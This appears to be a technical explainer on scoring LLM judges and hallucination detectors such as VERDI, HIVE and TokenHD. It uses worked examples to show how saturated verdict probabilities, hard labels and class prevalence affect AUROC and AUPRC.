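### Verdict probabilities above 0.999

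Qi and colleagues found a more extreme narrowing in judges that write a structured analysis and return a verdict in JSON. Their method, VERDI, has the judge extract the claims in a text, check each against a source document and combine the results into a yes or no. With GPT-4.1-mini on three public benchmarks, the verdict token had a probability above 0.999 in 99.4% to 100% of cases. The most likely cause is the judge's reasoning. Qi and colleagues describe the analysis as leading to the verdict, but their sample prompt names the final answer before the analysis, so the order of the JSON fields is uncertain.

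These probabilities did a poor job of separating the judge's correct verdicts from its mistaken ones. AUROC was 0.371 on SummEval (whether summaries are faithful to news articles), 0.523 on FEVER (factual claims) and 0.511 on SciFact (scientific claims). For three sizes of Qwen3.5, it ranged from 0.325 to 0.494 on SummEval and FEVER. A value below 0.5 means the judge tended to give higher probabilities to its mistaken verdicts than to its correct ones.

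All these figures concern confidence in the verdict, so Qi and colleagues' results don't show that the judge's logits would rank the answers badly. For example, a verifier might give four wrong answers scores for "wrong" of 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05, and one right answer a score of 0.04. Every wrong answer scores above the right one, so the answer score has an AUROC of 1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier makes one mistake, accepting the fourth wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95. Three of its four correct verdicts have a confidence of only 0.60, so the AUROC for verdict confidence is 0.25.

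Saturated scores can still vary, and AUROC depends only on their order. Qi and colleagues argue that rescaling couldn't help because values above 0.999 leave almost no variation to work with, but such values can be far apart as logit differences. A probability of 0.9991 corresponds to a logit difference of 7.0, and 0.99999 to one of 11.5. Identical probabilities would have produced an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The AUROC was 0.371, with a reported uncertainty of 0.03, so the scores did contain information, but they tended to rank the answers in the wrong order.

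Labelled examples could reveal that direction, and VERDI uses them to learn how to weight its own signals. Reversing Qwen3.5-27B's verdict probability would give an AUROC of 0.675 on SummEval, above VERDI's 0.637, but only 0.521 on FEVER, below VERDI's 0.560. Relying on a reversal is also risky because the direction may change with the judge or the dataset.

### Reading the analysis instead

VERDI computes a confidence score from the judge's written analysis, without calling the model again. It measures the share of steps whose conclusions agree with the final verdict, how one-sided the checks of individual claims were, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. It also counts words, hedges, negations and quotations. A logistic regression, trained on cases where people have labelled the right verdict, combines these seven features into the score.

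With GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI's AUROC was 0.717 on SummEval and 0.737 on FEVER, well below the 0.91 it reached on SciFact. Qi and colleagues also tried CoT-UQ, which they used to measure agreement among five sampled reasonings. On subsets of 500 examples, CoT-UQ scored 0.652 on SummEval and 0.582 on FEVER, while VERDI scored 0.667 and 0.737 on the same subsets using a fifth as many calls. Sampling did better than the saturated probabilities. Five samples allow few distinct levels of agreement, and more samples might have helped.

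Agreement between the steps and the verdict can be low even when the verdict is right. A single unsupported claim is enough to reject a text, so a correct "no" can follow an analysis in which most steps found nothing wrong. Agreement can also be high when the verdict is wrong. In 59% of the judge's mistakes on FEVER, at least four-fifths of the steps agreed with the verdict. On the in-house data, adding the other three features to the four word counts did not help, as the word counts alone scored 0.843 and all seven features scored 0.832.

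Verdict probabilities did much better on Qi and colleagues' in-house checks of AI-generated text about jobs and applicants. The table gives the AUROC for confidence in GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts.

| Check | Verdict probability | Written confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text make claims about the applicant? | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Are those claims accurate? | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
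| Are the job details accurate? | 0.706 | – | 0.915 |
| Are the skills relevant? | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Is the text logically plausible? | 0.905 | – | 0.905 |
| Is the grammar sound? | 0.995 | – | 1.000 |
| Does it avoid exaggerated promises? | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

The verdict probability scored highest on the first check and tied on plausibility and, according to Qi and colleagues, on grammar. VERDI did best on the checks that compare details with a document, where the analysis has several steps that can disagree. The verdict probability's lead on the first check rests on little evidence, because the judge was right on 98.7% of 476 texts, leaving about six mistakes to rank. The probability still scored above chance on all seven checks, so it is worth testing on the intended task before discarding it.

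### Why HIVE puts the decision first

HIVE's verifier also returns JSON, but it writes the decision before the rationale, so the decision logits are computed before it has generated an argument for either verdict. If the rationale came first, the verifier would follow its template and write that the answer is likely hallucinated, with "Leda" as the suspect word, before generating the digit. The digit 0 would be almost certain by then, however uncertain the verdict was at the start.

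The order of the fields doesn't guarantee well-spread scores, since training on thousands of labelled digits can also push logits apart. HIVE's AUROCs of 85.7 to 92.4 show that its scores rank answers well, but not whether they cluster near 0 and 1.

A verifier that gives its verdict first can't work through intermediate steps in writing, which is a drawback on questions that need several steps. This matters less for HIVE's short factual questions than it would for mathematics. For harder tasks, a developer could sample several chains of reasoning, read the decision logits after each and average the scores.

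### What a provider returns

All methods based on logits require access to them, which a developer who runs an open model has. A provider's API may instead return log-probabilities, which work just as well for two verdicts because their difference equals the difference between the logits. If the API lists only the most likely tokens, the losing verdict may be missing when the winner is nearly certain. The probability of the last listed token is then an upper limit on the missing verdict's probability, but it can't give an exact score.

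Qi and colleagues surveyed access to log-probabilities as of March 2026. Anthropic provided none for any Claude model. OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them while reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 returned them only with reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-4.1-mini still offered them, while several other providers documented no support. Providers may have changed these rules since, so a design that depends on log-probabilities should be checked against the current documentation for the exact model and settings.

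Without log-probabilities, a developer can still get a score from sampled verdicts, a written confidence or the analysis. Written confidence failed on the activation oracles, but it scored between 0.610 and 0.851 on the four in-house checks where Qi and colleagues tested it. It was also the best method for exaggerated promises. VERDI reached an AUROC of 0.755 on SummEval, 0.662 on FEVER and 0.798 on SciFact with GPT-5.4-mini, which returned no log-probabilities while reasoning.

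## What does AUROC measure, and what does a hard label lose?

AUROC can be computed from either hard labels or continuous scores, but the same verifier's AUROC can be about ten points lower with hard labels because of how the metric counts ties.

### Counting pairs

Suppose a verifier scores six answers to the question about Castor and Pollux. The scores are again invented. Timandra was another of the twins' sisters, but not Hermione's mother.

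| Answer | In fact | Score for "wrong" | Right answers with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leda | wrong | 0.90 | 3 |
| Helen of Sparta | right | 0.70 | – |
| Timandra | wrong | 0.60 | 2 |
| Clytemnestra | wrong | 0.40 | 2 |
| Helen | right | 0.35 | – |
| Helen of Troy | right | 0.20 | – |

Three wrong answers and three right ones make nine pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in seven of them, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. In general, with $n_W$ wrong answers (indexed by $i$) and $n_R$ right ones (indexed by $j$),

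$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_W n_R}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

### The same number as an area

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. With a threshold above 0.90, the verifier flags nothing and the curve is at the bottom left corner. Each wrong answer that the threshold passes on its way down raises the curve by 1/3, and each right answer moves it 1/3 to the right. In the example the curve goes up for Leda, right for Helen of Sparta, up twice for Timandra and Clytemnestra, and right twice for the last two answers. The area below it consists of three columns, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 1/3, 1 and 1:

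$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + 1 + 1\right) = \tfrac{7}{9}.$$

This is the same pair count, because each column represents one right answer and its height is the share of wrong answers that score above it.

If Timandra also scored 0.70, she and Helen of Sparta would pass the threshold together, and the curve would move diagonally. The diagonal would cut the small square for this pair in half, so the pair would count as half and AUROC would be 7.5/9, or 0.83. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019) connects this half credit to the trapezoidal rule for computing areas and to the treatment of ties in the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which underlies much of the statistical theory for comparing AUROCs.

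Giving ties half credit is a well-founded convention. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) describes two rarer alternatives, an optimistic rule that gives ties full credit and a pessimistic rule that gives them none. A verifier that gave every answer the same score would have an AUROC of 1 under the optimistic rule and 0 under the pessimistic one. Half credit gives it 0.5, the same as guessing, which is appropriate because its scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

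### What leaves AUROC unchanged

Applying the sigmoid or any other strictly increasing function $g$ to the scores does not change AUROC, because $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$, and equal scores stay equal. For example, squaring the six scores turns 0.90 into 0.81 and 0.20 into 0.04, but AUROC is still 7/9.

Prevalence, the share of answers that are wrong, doesn't appear in the formula either, because every pair contains one wrong answer and one right one. If the test set held ten copies of each right answer, prevalence would fall from 50% to 9%. There would be 90 pairs, 70 of them in the correct order, so AUROC would still be 7/9, but AUPRC would fall. AUROC can still differ between datasets with different error rates, because a benchmark with fewer errors may also have errors that are harder to spot, which would change the scores.

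Rounding scores can change AUROC because it creates ties. A hard label is the extreme case of rounding, replacing every score above the threshold with 1 and every other score with 0.

### Why a hard label's AUROC is its balanced accuracy

A hard label is a score with only two values, so the pair-counting formula still applies. Let $t$ be the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. If we draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random, their labels have four possible combinations.

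| Wrong answer | Right answer | Probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | $t(1-f)$ | 1 |
| Flagged | Flagged | $tf$ | ½ |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | $(1-t)(1-f)$ | ½ |
| Not flagged | Flagged | $(1-t)f$ | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by its credit and adding up gives

$$t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}tf + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)(1-f) = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}.$$

This is the average of $t$ and $1-f$, which is balanced accuracy.

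With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier in the example flags Leda, Helen of Sparta and Timandra. Then $t$ is 2/3 and $f$ is 1/3, so the hard label's AUROC is 2/3, compared with 7/9 for the score. The two differ only on pairs in which both answers get the same verdict. There are four such pairs, for which the label earns two points of credit. The score orders three of the four correctly and earns three. If $q$ is the share of pairs that the label ties and $a$ is the share of those that the score orders correctly, then

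$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{label}} = q\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Here that is 4/9 × 1/4, or 1/9.

AUROC can be calculated for a hard label, and Gulati and Wunder describe the result as mathematically valid, but it adds no information beyond balanced accuracy. The hard label's ROC curve has only one point between its two corners, so it doesn't show how the verifier would perform at any other threshold. Zhao and colleagues cite support for AUROC and AUPRC as an advantage of the continuous score over the hard label, which is mistaken if taken literally.

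### HIVE with and without its score

Zhao and colleagues compare the hard label and continuous score from HIVE's verdict on Dream's answers to TriviaQA, but they report no AUROC for the hard label. Specificity is the share of correct answers that HIVE does not flag.

| Reading | AUROC | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Specificity | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-logit score | 92.36 | 87.76 | 83.63 | 78.53 | 85.29 |
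| Hard label | – | 86.53 | 82.69 | 77.95 | 84.94 |

The identity gives the hard label an AUROC of about 0.83 (82.7%), compared with 0.92 for the score. The 0.83 is approximate because the figures in the hard-label row are not quite consistent. The balanced accuracy and specificity imply a true positive rate of 87.4%. Since 61.4% of the answers are wrong, F1 should then be 86.9 and accuracy 83.8, but the table gives 86.53 and 84.94, and rounding can't explain the differences. The printed F1 and accuracy would imply a balanced accuracy of 86.8, but only with a specificity of about 95%, far from the table's 77.95%. None of these readings brings the hard label's AUROC close to 0.92.

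The decisions hardly differ, despite the drop of nearly ten points. F1 is 1.23 points lower for the hard label, and balanced accuracy is 0.94 points lower. Even this small difference probably comes from using different thresholds. Writing the more likely digit is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5, while the figures for the score use the threshold that gave the highest F1 on validation data.

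The AUROC gap of 9.67 points therefore has two parts. The poorer threshold accounts for about 0.94 points. The other 8.73 are the difference between the score's AUROC and its balanced accuracy at the chosen threshold, and they would remain if the hard label used that threshold too. At that threshold, the verdicts order 69.7% of pairs correctly, order 2.4% wrongly and tie the other 27.9%. To reach an AUROC of 92.36, the score must order about 81% of the tied pairs correctly, and the hard label discards that ordering.

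A hard label loses the order among flagged answers, which matters when someone has to choose which ones to check. HIVE flags about 8,800 of the 13,973 test answers. With only the hard labels, a team with time to check 1,000 of those would have to pick them at random. A system that withholds every flagged answer doesn't need the order.

The loss also distorts comparisons between one verifier's scores and another's verdicts. The text-only control has an AUROC of 88.54 from its scores but only 78.28, its balanced accuracy, from its verdicts. Comparing HIVE's scores with the control's verdicts would show HIVE ahead by 14 points, although the hidden states account for only 3.82 of them. If HIVE's hard labels were compared with the control's scores, HIVE would appear almost six points behind, even though its decisions are better.

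### When the threshold is the larger problem

Gulati and Wunder found still larger gaps in judges not trained for the task. Three open models each answered problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, then judged their own solutions with a yes or no. The judge's score is the probability of "yes", renormalised over the two verdicts. The probe is a small network trained on attention-head outputs from the same judging pass. All figures are AUROCs.

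| Model and benchmark | Verdict | Judge's score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

On GSM8K, the Qwen probe beats the judge's verdict by 0.276 but trails the judge's score by 0.015, a difference too small to show whether the probe or the score is better. The probe's apparent advantage came entirely from reading the judge's verdict token instead of that token's probability. Gulati and Wunder therefore compare the probe with the score and use the verdict only as a diagnostic.

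Lost ranking explains most of HIVE's gap, but not Qwen's on GSM8K. Let $J$ be the largest value of $t - f$ at any threshold, so that the best balanced accuracy is $(1+J)/2$. A ROC curve that never rises more than $J$ above the diagonal can enclose an area of at most

$$1 - \frac{(1-J)^2}{2}.$$

An AUROC of 0.873 requires $J$ to be at least 0.496, so some threshold on Qwen's scores must have a balanced accuracy of at least 0.748. The verdict's balanced accuracy is 0.582, and more than half of the 0.291 gap between that and the AUROC comes from a poorly placed threshold.

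Most scores were also extreme, with 1,260 of 1,319 either at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. They still took 137 different values, and 58 answers shared the most common score. A better threshold is probably very close to 1, because the judge approves most solutions. Finding it requires labelled answers, which an untrained judge otherwise doesn't need.

### Binary critics and a continuous detector

A similar mismatch affects the comparison of hallucination detectors in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, May 2026). The paper introduces TokenHD, a family of small models trained to score each token of a solution for belonging to an error. It compares TokenHD with critics, which are larger language models that read a solution and list the passages they judge to be mistaken. Each token in a listed passage gets a score of 1, and every other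 token gets 0. The labels come from GPT-5 and o3, and the positive class is tokens that belong to an error.

The largest TokenHD model, with eight billion parameters, had a higher AUROC than every critic on all four math benchmarks. The strongest critic was OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Benchmark | F1, TokenHD-8B | F1, o4-mini | AUROC, TokenHD-8B | AUROC, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 64.6 | 71.4 | 0.888 | 0.849 |
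| OlympiadBench-Math | 68.5 | 70.3 | 0.900 | 0.829 |
| AIME-2024 | 63.6 | 67.7 | 0.874 | 0.788 |
| AIME-2025 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 0.895 | 0.823 |

When both models' outputs are reduced to yes or no for each token, o4-mini has the higher F1 on every benchmark. TokenHD has the higher AUROC on every benchmark when its continuous scores are compared with o4-mini's yes-or-no verdicts. Part of the reversal may arise because F1 is averaged over solutions, while AUROC pools the tokens of all incorrect solutions. But o4-mini's AUROCs, in the last column, are also just balanced accuracies, because its verdicts are yes or no. To compare the models on the same basis, a test would also apply a threshold to TokenHD's scores and use balanced accuracy for both.

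Min and colleagues defend the asymmetry as "a genuine capability difference". They argue that a critic's list can't express degrees of confidence, and that a critic that misses an error gives every token in the solution a score of zero. TokenHD produces graded scores in a single pass, without writing an analysis. This is a fair point for a developer choosing between the two as they stand, because a critic that returns only a list can't rank the tokens it left out.

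It is a weaker argument about what the models can recognise, because the evaluation ignores the probabilities a critic computes as it writes. Two of the four critics, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, are open models, so anyone can read their logits. The critics list passages rather than giving a verdict on each token, so a researcher would need to change the prompt, for instance by asking about one sentence at a time and reading the probability of "yes". This would not work for o4-mini if it does not return log-probabilities, as Qi and colleagues found with OpenAI's reasoning models during reasoning.

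Repeated critiques would give a graded score even without logits. To make TokenHD's training labels, Min and colleagues already run each critic several times on the same solution and average the results, so a token flagged in three of five runs would get 0.6. Doing the same in the test would take several times as many calls, but it would show how much of TokenHD's lead depends on the critics' scores being binary.

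TokenHD's lead over o4-mini is between 0.04 and 0.09. HIVE lost about 0.10 when its score was discarded, and the judges in Gulati and Wunder's study lost between 0.14 and 0.29, so a similar loss for o4-mini could easily account for the whole lead. However, these tasks differ, and the size of o4-mini's loss is unknown. TokenHD's advantage over the other three critics is more secure, because it also has a higher F1 than each of them on all four benchmarks.

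### Calibration and unused thresholds

A score is calibrated if, for example, answers scored 0.90 are wrong about 90% of the time. AUROC can't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the first example by ten would leave AUROC at 7/9, but Leda's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.09. Someone who treated the scores as probabilities and released every answer with less than a 10% chance of being wrong would then release all six. Gulati and Wunder report no calibration measure for their probe, since their uses need only a ranking. The probe's training also repeats examples from the rarer class, which shifts the scores away from true probabilities. A developer who wanted probabilities would have to add a calibration step and test it.

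AUROC also covers the whole curve, including thresholds at which a verifier would flag most of the right answers. Gulati and Wunder point out that it gives a review of 80% of answers as much weight as a review of 5%. Two verifiers can therefore have the same AUROC even if one finds more errors among the few answers a person has time to check. Suppose a second verifier ranks the six answers, from most to least suspect, as Leda, Timandra, Helen of Sparta, Helen, Clytemnestra and Helen of Troy. The wrong answers, Leda, Timandra and Clytemnestra, rank above three, three and one of the right answers respectively, so the AUROC is again 7/9. A person who checked the top two answers would find two errors with this verifier and one with the first.

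## How should AUPRC be read at different error rates?

Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on prevalence, here the share of answers that are wrong, because precision does. An AUPRC of 0.87 can therefore mean that a verifier ranks answers well or that it barely beats guessing, depending on that share.

### From prevalence to precision

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Out of all answers, the verifier correctly flags a share $\pi t$ and mistakenly flags a share $(1-\pi)f$, so its precision is

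$$P = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A verifier with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$ flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 80 of 100 answers are wrong, it flags 64 wrong answers and 2 right ones on average, so its precision is 0.97. If only 6 are wrong, it flags 4.8 wrong answers and 9.4 right ones on average, so its precision is 0.34. In both cases a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by $t/f = 8$, but those odds start at 4 to 1 in the first case and about 1 to 16 in the second. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) lower the prevalence to 0.1% at the same operating point, where precision is 0.008 while balanced accuracy is still 0.85.

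A verifier's precision can fall when a developer moves it from a benchmark to a more accurate target model. On Dream's answers to TriviaQA, HIVE's chosen threshold has a true positive rate of 0.887 and a false positive rate of 0.215, which gives a precision of 0.87. If only 6% of answers were wrong and both rates stayed the same, precision would be 0.21. The rates would probably change too, since a better model's errors may be harder to spot.

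### Average precision, step by step

Average precision lowers the threshold through every distinct score. At each one it multiplies the precision by the recall gained there, and it adds up the results:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_m (R_m - R_{m-1})\,P_m .$$

If no scores tie, this is the mean of the precision at each wrong answer. The first verifier in the previous section ranked six answers, from most to least suspect, as Leda, Helen of Sparta, Timandra, Clytemnestra, Helen and Helen of Troy. The wrong answers (Leda, Timandra and Clytemnestra) are in places 1, 3 and 4, where precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so average precision is 0.81. The second verifier put the wrong answers in places 1, 2 and 5, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/5, so its average precision is 0.87. Both have an AUROC of 7/9, but the second has a higher average precision because its top two places are both wrong answers.

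### What guessing scores

If a score is unrelated to correctness, any threshold flags the same share of wrong answers as of right ones, apart from chance variation. Setting $t = f$ in the formula then gives $P = \pi$, so the precision-recall curve is flat at the prevalence $\pi$ and the area under it is also $\pi$. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, call this a moving baseline, whereas AUROC's baseline is fixed at 0.5. A verifier that gives every answer the same score has an average precision of exactly $\pi$.

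In small samples, the expected average precision of a random ranking is higher than the prevalence. With one wrong answer and one right one, the prevalence is 0.5, but the two possible rankings have average precisions of 1 and 0.5, for a mean of 0.75. Baygin and colleagues put the expected value at 0.512 for 100 answers of each kind. The excess is negligible in HIVE's test sets, the smallest of which has 1,752 answers.

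HIVE's benchmarks have high AUPRC baselines because between 61% and 83% of the target models' answers are wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare HIVE with several methods, including perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the target model. On LLaDA's answers to TriviaQA, perplexity has an AUROC of 50.42% and an AUPRC of 64.29%. Both are at chance, since the AUPRC baseline is the error rate, which is 64.26% here. A reader who didn't know the error rate could mistake that AUPRC for modest skill.

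Comparing AUPRC across benchmarks can mislead more seriously. For Dream, perplexity reaches an AUPRC of 87.00 on NQOpenLike, and semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, reaches 86.92 on TriviaQA, but their AUROCs are 60.13 and 81.92. The AUPRCs match only because 82.58% of the answers are wrong on NQOpenLike, compared with 61.40% on TriviaQA.

### Rescaling HIVE's results

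A simple correction measures how far AUPRC has moved from chance towards a perfect score:

$$\text{rescaled AUPRC} = \frac{\text{AUPRC} - \pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

The correction sets chance performance to 0 and keeps perfect performance at 1. Perplexity's AUPRC of 87.00 becomes 25% and semantic entropy's 86.92 becomes 66%, which fits their AUROCs much better. The next table applies the correction to HIVE's gain over its text-only control. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

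| Target model and benchmark | Wrong answers | Control AUPRC | HIVE AUPRC | Gain | Rescaled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, HotpotQA | 77.51 | 96.27 | 97.37 | 1.10 | 4.9 |
| Dream, NQOpenLike | 82.58 | 95.39 | 96.60 | 1.21 | 6.9 |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 61.40 | 91.75 | 95.37 | 3.62 | 9.4 |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 75.43 | 94.73 | 96.48 | 1.75 | 7.1 |
| LLaDA, NQOpenLike | 82.84 | 94.05 | 96.95 | 2.90 | 16.9 |
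| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 64.26 | 90.90 | 93.98 | 3.08 | 8.6 |

On LLaDA, the raw AUPRC gains are nearly equal, at 2.90 points on NQOpenLike and 3.08 on TriviaQA. But a perfect score is only 17.16 points above chance on NQOpenLike, compared with 35.74 on TriviaQA, so the rescaled gain is about twice as large on NQOpenLike. The average raw gain across the six settings, 2.28 points, also looks small partly because there was little room to improve. After rescaling, the average gain is 9.0 points.

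The factor of two depends on how the gain is measured, though. AUROC rose by similar amounts on the two benchmarks, 4.60 and 4.26 points. On NQOpenLike, HIVE closed 49% of the gap between the control's AUPRC and a perfect score, compared with 34% on TriviaQA, a ratio of about 1.4. The rescaled gains are also uncertain because the prevalences describe each whole dataset, not just its test answers. If prevalence in the NQOpenLike test set differed by up to one point, the rescaled gain there would be between 16 and 18.

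### What rescaling leaves behind

Rescaling doesn't fully remove prevalence, and a formula from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, shows why. Draw a wrong answer at random and set the threshold at its score. Let $f$ be the false positive rate at that threshold and $F$ the share of all answers that the verifier flags. Averaging over the wrong answers,

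$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f}{F}\right].$$

Substituting the second expression into the rescaling formula gives $1 - \mathbb{E}[f/F]$. The factor $1-\pi$ cancels, but the prevalence $\pi$ remains in $F = \pi t + (1-\pi)f$.

Copying some of the six answers changes the prevalence without changing how the first verifier scores them.

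| Test set | Prevalence | AUROC | Average precision | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of each right answer | 9% | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| The original six answers | 50% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Four copies of each wrong answer | 80% | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Baygin and colleagues did the same with simulated scores. Average precision fell from 0.884 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.354 at 1%, while AUROC stayed at 0.866. Rescaling average precision so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1 turns those two values into 0.77 and 0.35, so most of the gap remains. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried this rescaling, as well as subtracting the baseline and dividing by it. None of these methods removed the effect of prevalence, because that effect depends on the shape of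 each classifier's curve.

Rescaled AUPRC therefore helps readers see when a high score is mostly baseline, but it can't rank verifiers tested at different error rates. It isn't needed to compare two verifiers on the same test set, since rescaling never changes their order.

The precision-recall-gain curve is a more elaborate correction that transforms precision and recall before computing the area. It also puts chance at zero, but the area has no lower limit. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict where species live, one model's worst result was −71.6 against a median of 0.87. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, warns that the area is often ill-defined for small samples in which positives are rare.

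### Looking for right answers instead

Someone who wants to publish only trustworthy answers might treat right answers as the positive class. The chance-level AUPRC in HIVE's six settings would then fall to between 17% and 39%. The measured AUPRC would change by more than this baseline, because the answers most likely to be right would be at the top of the list.

The six answers show that a comparison between verifiers can reverse depending on whether the task is to find wrong answers or right ones. The first verifier has an average precision of 0.81 for finding wrong answers and 0.87 for finding right ones. The second has 0.87 for wrong answers and 0.81 for right ones. The first makes its mistake near the suspect end of the list, where it ranks Helen of Sparta, a right answer, as more suspect than two wrong ones. The second makes its worst mistake near the trusted end, where it ranks Clytemnestra,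 a wrong answer, as less suspect than two right ones. Prevalence is 50% in both cases, so a difference in baseline does not explain the reversal.

Zhao and colleagues report AUPRC only for wrong answers, but HIVE's results at its threshold on Dream and TriviaQA give some idea of how often the answers it accepts are right. There, 87% of the answers HIVE flags are wrong, and 81% of those it accepts are right. If HIVE flagged the same shares of wrong and right answers at NQOpenLike's higher error rate, 95% of the flagged answers would be wrong, but only 60% of the accepted ones would be right. An AUPRC of 96.60 on NQOpenLike therefore does not show that the answers HIVE accepts are reliable.

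### Straight lines and hard labels

When many answers share a score, the threshold passes all of them at once, which leaves a gap in the curve. A straight line fills the gap correctly on a ROC curve but not on a precision-recall curve, as *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) explains. Suppose there are 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One threshold finds 5 positives with 5 false positives, and the next finds 10 with 30, so precision falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Breaking the ties at random would add about five false positives for each new positive. At 8 positives there would be 20 false positives and a precision of 0.29, whereas a straight line gives 0.35.

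The error grows with the width of the gap. In a more extreme example from the same paper, a curve has one real point, at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. A straight line from there to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50, while the correct interpolation gives 0.031. Average precision avoids this error by using the precision at the end of each step instead of drawing lines between points. The AUPRC value can therefore depend on the software used, and *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* documents disagreements between tools in computational biology.

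A hard label leaves the widest gaps of all, because its curve has only two real points. The verifier either flags the answers it calls wrong, with recall $t$ and precision $P$, or flags everything, with recall 1 and precision $\pi$. Its average precision is

$$\text{AP}_{\text{label}} = tP + (1-t)\pi .$$

For HIVE's hard label on Dream and TriviaQA, $t = 0.874$ and $P = 0.863$, which gives an AUPRC of about 83.2%, compared with 95.37% for the decision-logit score. Breaking ties at random would raise the label's AUPRC only to about 84.5%. Connecting the points with straight lines, starting from the usual artificial point at recall 0 and precision 1, would raise it to about 90.7% and hide more than half of the gap between the label and the score.

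### Does imbalance call for AUPRC?

Researchers often recommend AUPRC over AUROC when one class is rare, usually citing Davis and Goadrich. They warned that ROC curves can make a classifier look too good on heavily skewed data, because thousands of extra false positives barely change the false positive rate when there are many negatives. They also proved that, on a fixed dataset, one classifier's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two classifiers differently only if their curves cross.

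When the curves cross, the classifier with the higher AUROC can have a much lower AUPRC. In an example from the same paper with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while another has 0.875 and 0.038. The first classifier ranks over half the positives near the top but does poorly on the rest.

Saito and Rehmsmeier made the case for precision-recall plots more fully. They simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which placed more positives at the top of its ranking, and their precision-recall curves showed this difference. For the classifier with fewer positives at the top, a threshold that found 500 of 1,000 positives also produced 160 false positives among 1,000 negatives, or 1,600 among 10,000. The point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases, but precision falls from about 75% to about 25% with the larger number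 of negatives.

They also tested tools that search for a type of short RNA gene, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The tool with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054. Another tool had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. A biologist who could test only the top candidates might well prefer the second tool.

McDermott and colleagues accept that the two measures differ but deny that imbalance is the reason to choose between them. They consider swapping two adjacent answers that are ranked in the wrong order. Every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but AUPRC rises more when the swap is nearer the top. In the six-answer example, the first verifier could swap Helen of Sparta with Timandra, and the second could swap Helen with Clytemnestra. Either swap adds 1/9 to AUROC. Although the classes are balanced, at 50% prevalence, average precision rises by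 0.11 for the first verifier and by only 0.05 for the second, whose mistake is lower in the ranking.

They recommend AUROC for general comparisons and where missing a positive is a serious error, and AUPRC where false positives are serious and only the highest-scoring cases lead to action. For a verifier, a missed positive is a wrong answer that reaches the user. AUROC doesn't give such misses extra weight either, so it suits this case better than AUPRC but still not well.

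They also raise a concern about fairness. If positives are much more common in one group than in another, then under certain assumptions the correction that raises AUPRC most will be in the group with the higher rate. In one simulation, where positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other, selecting for AUPRC lowered AUROC in the 1% group. The evidence from real data is weaker, and results were mixed where the groups had similar rates. A verifier tuned for AUPRC on mixed topics might improve most on the topics where the target model often fails.

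McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommended AUPRC because of class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who had argued that the precision-recall curve gives a more informative picture, not that the area under it is a better way to choose a model.

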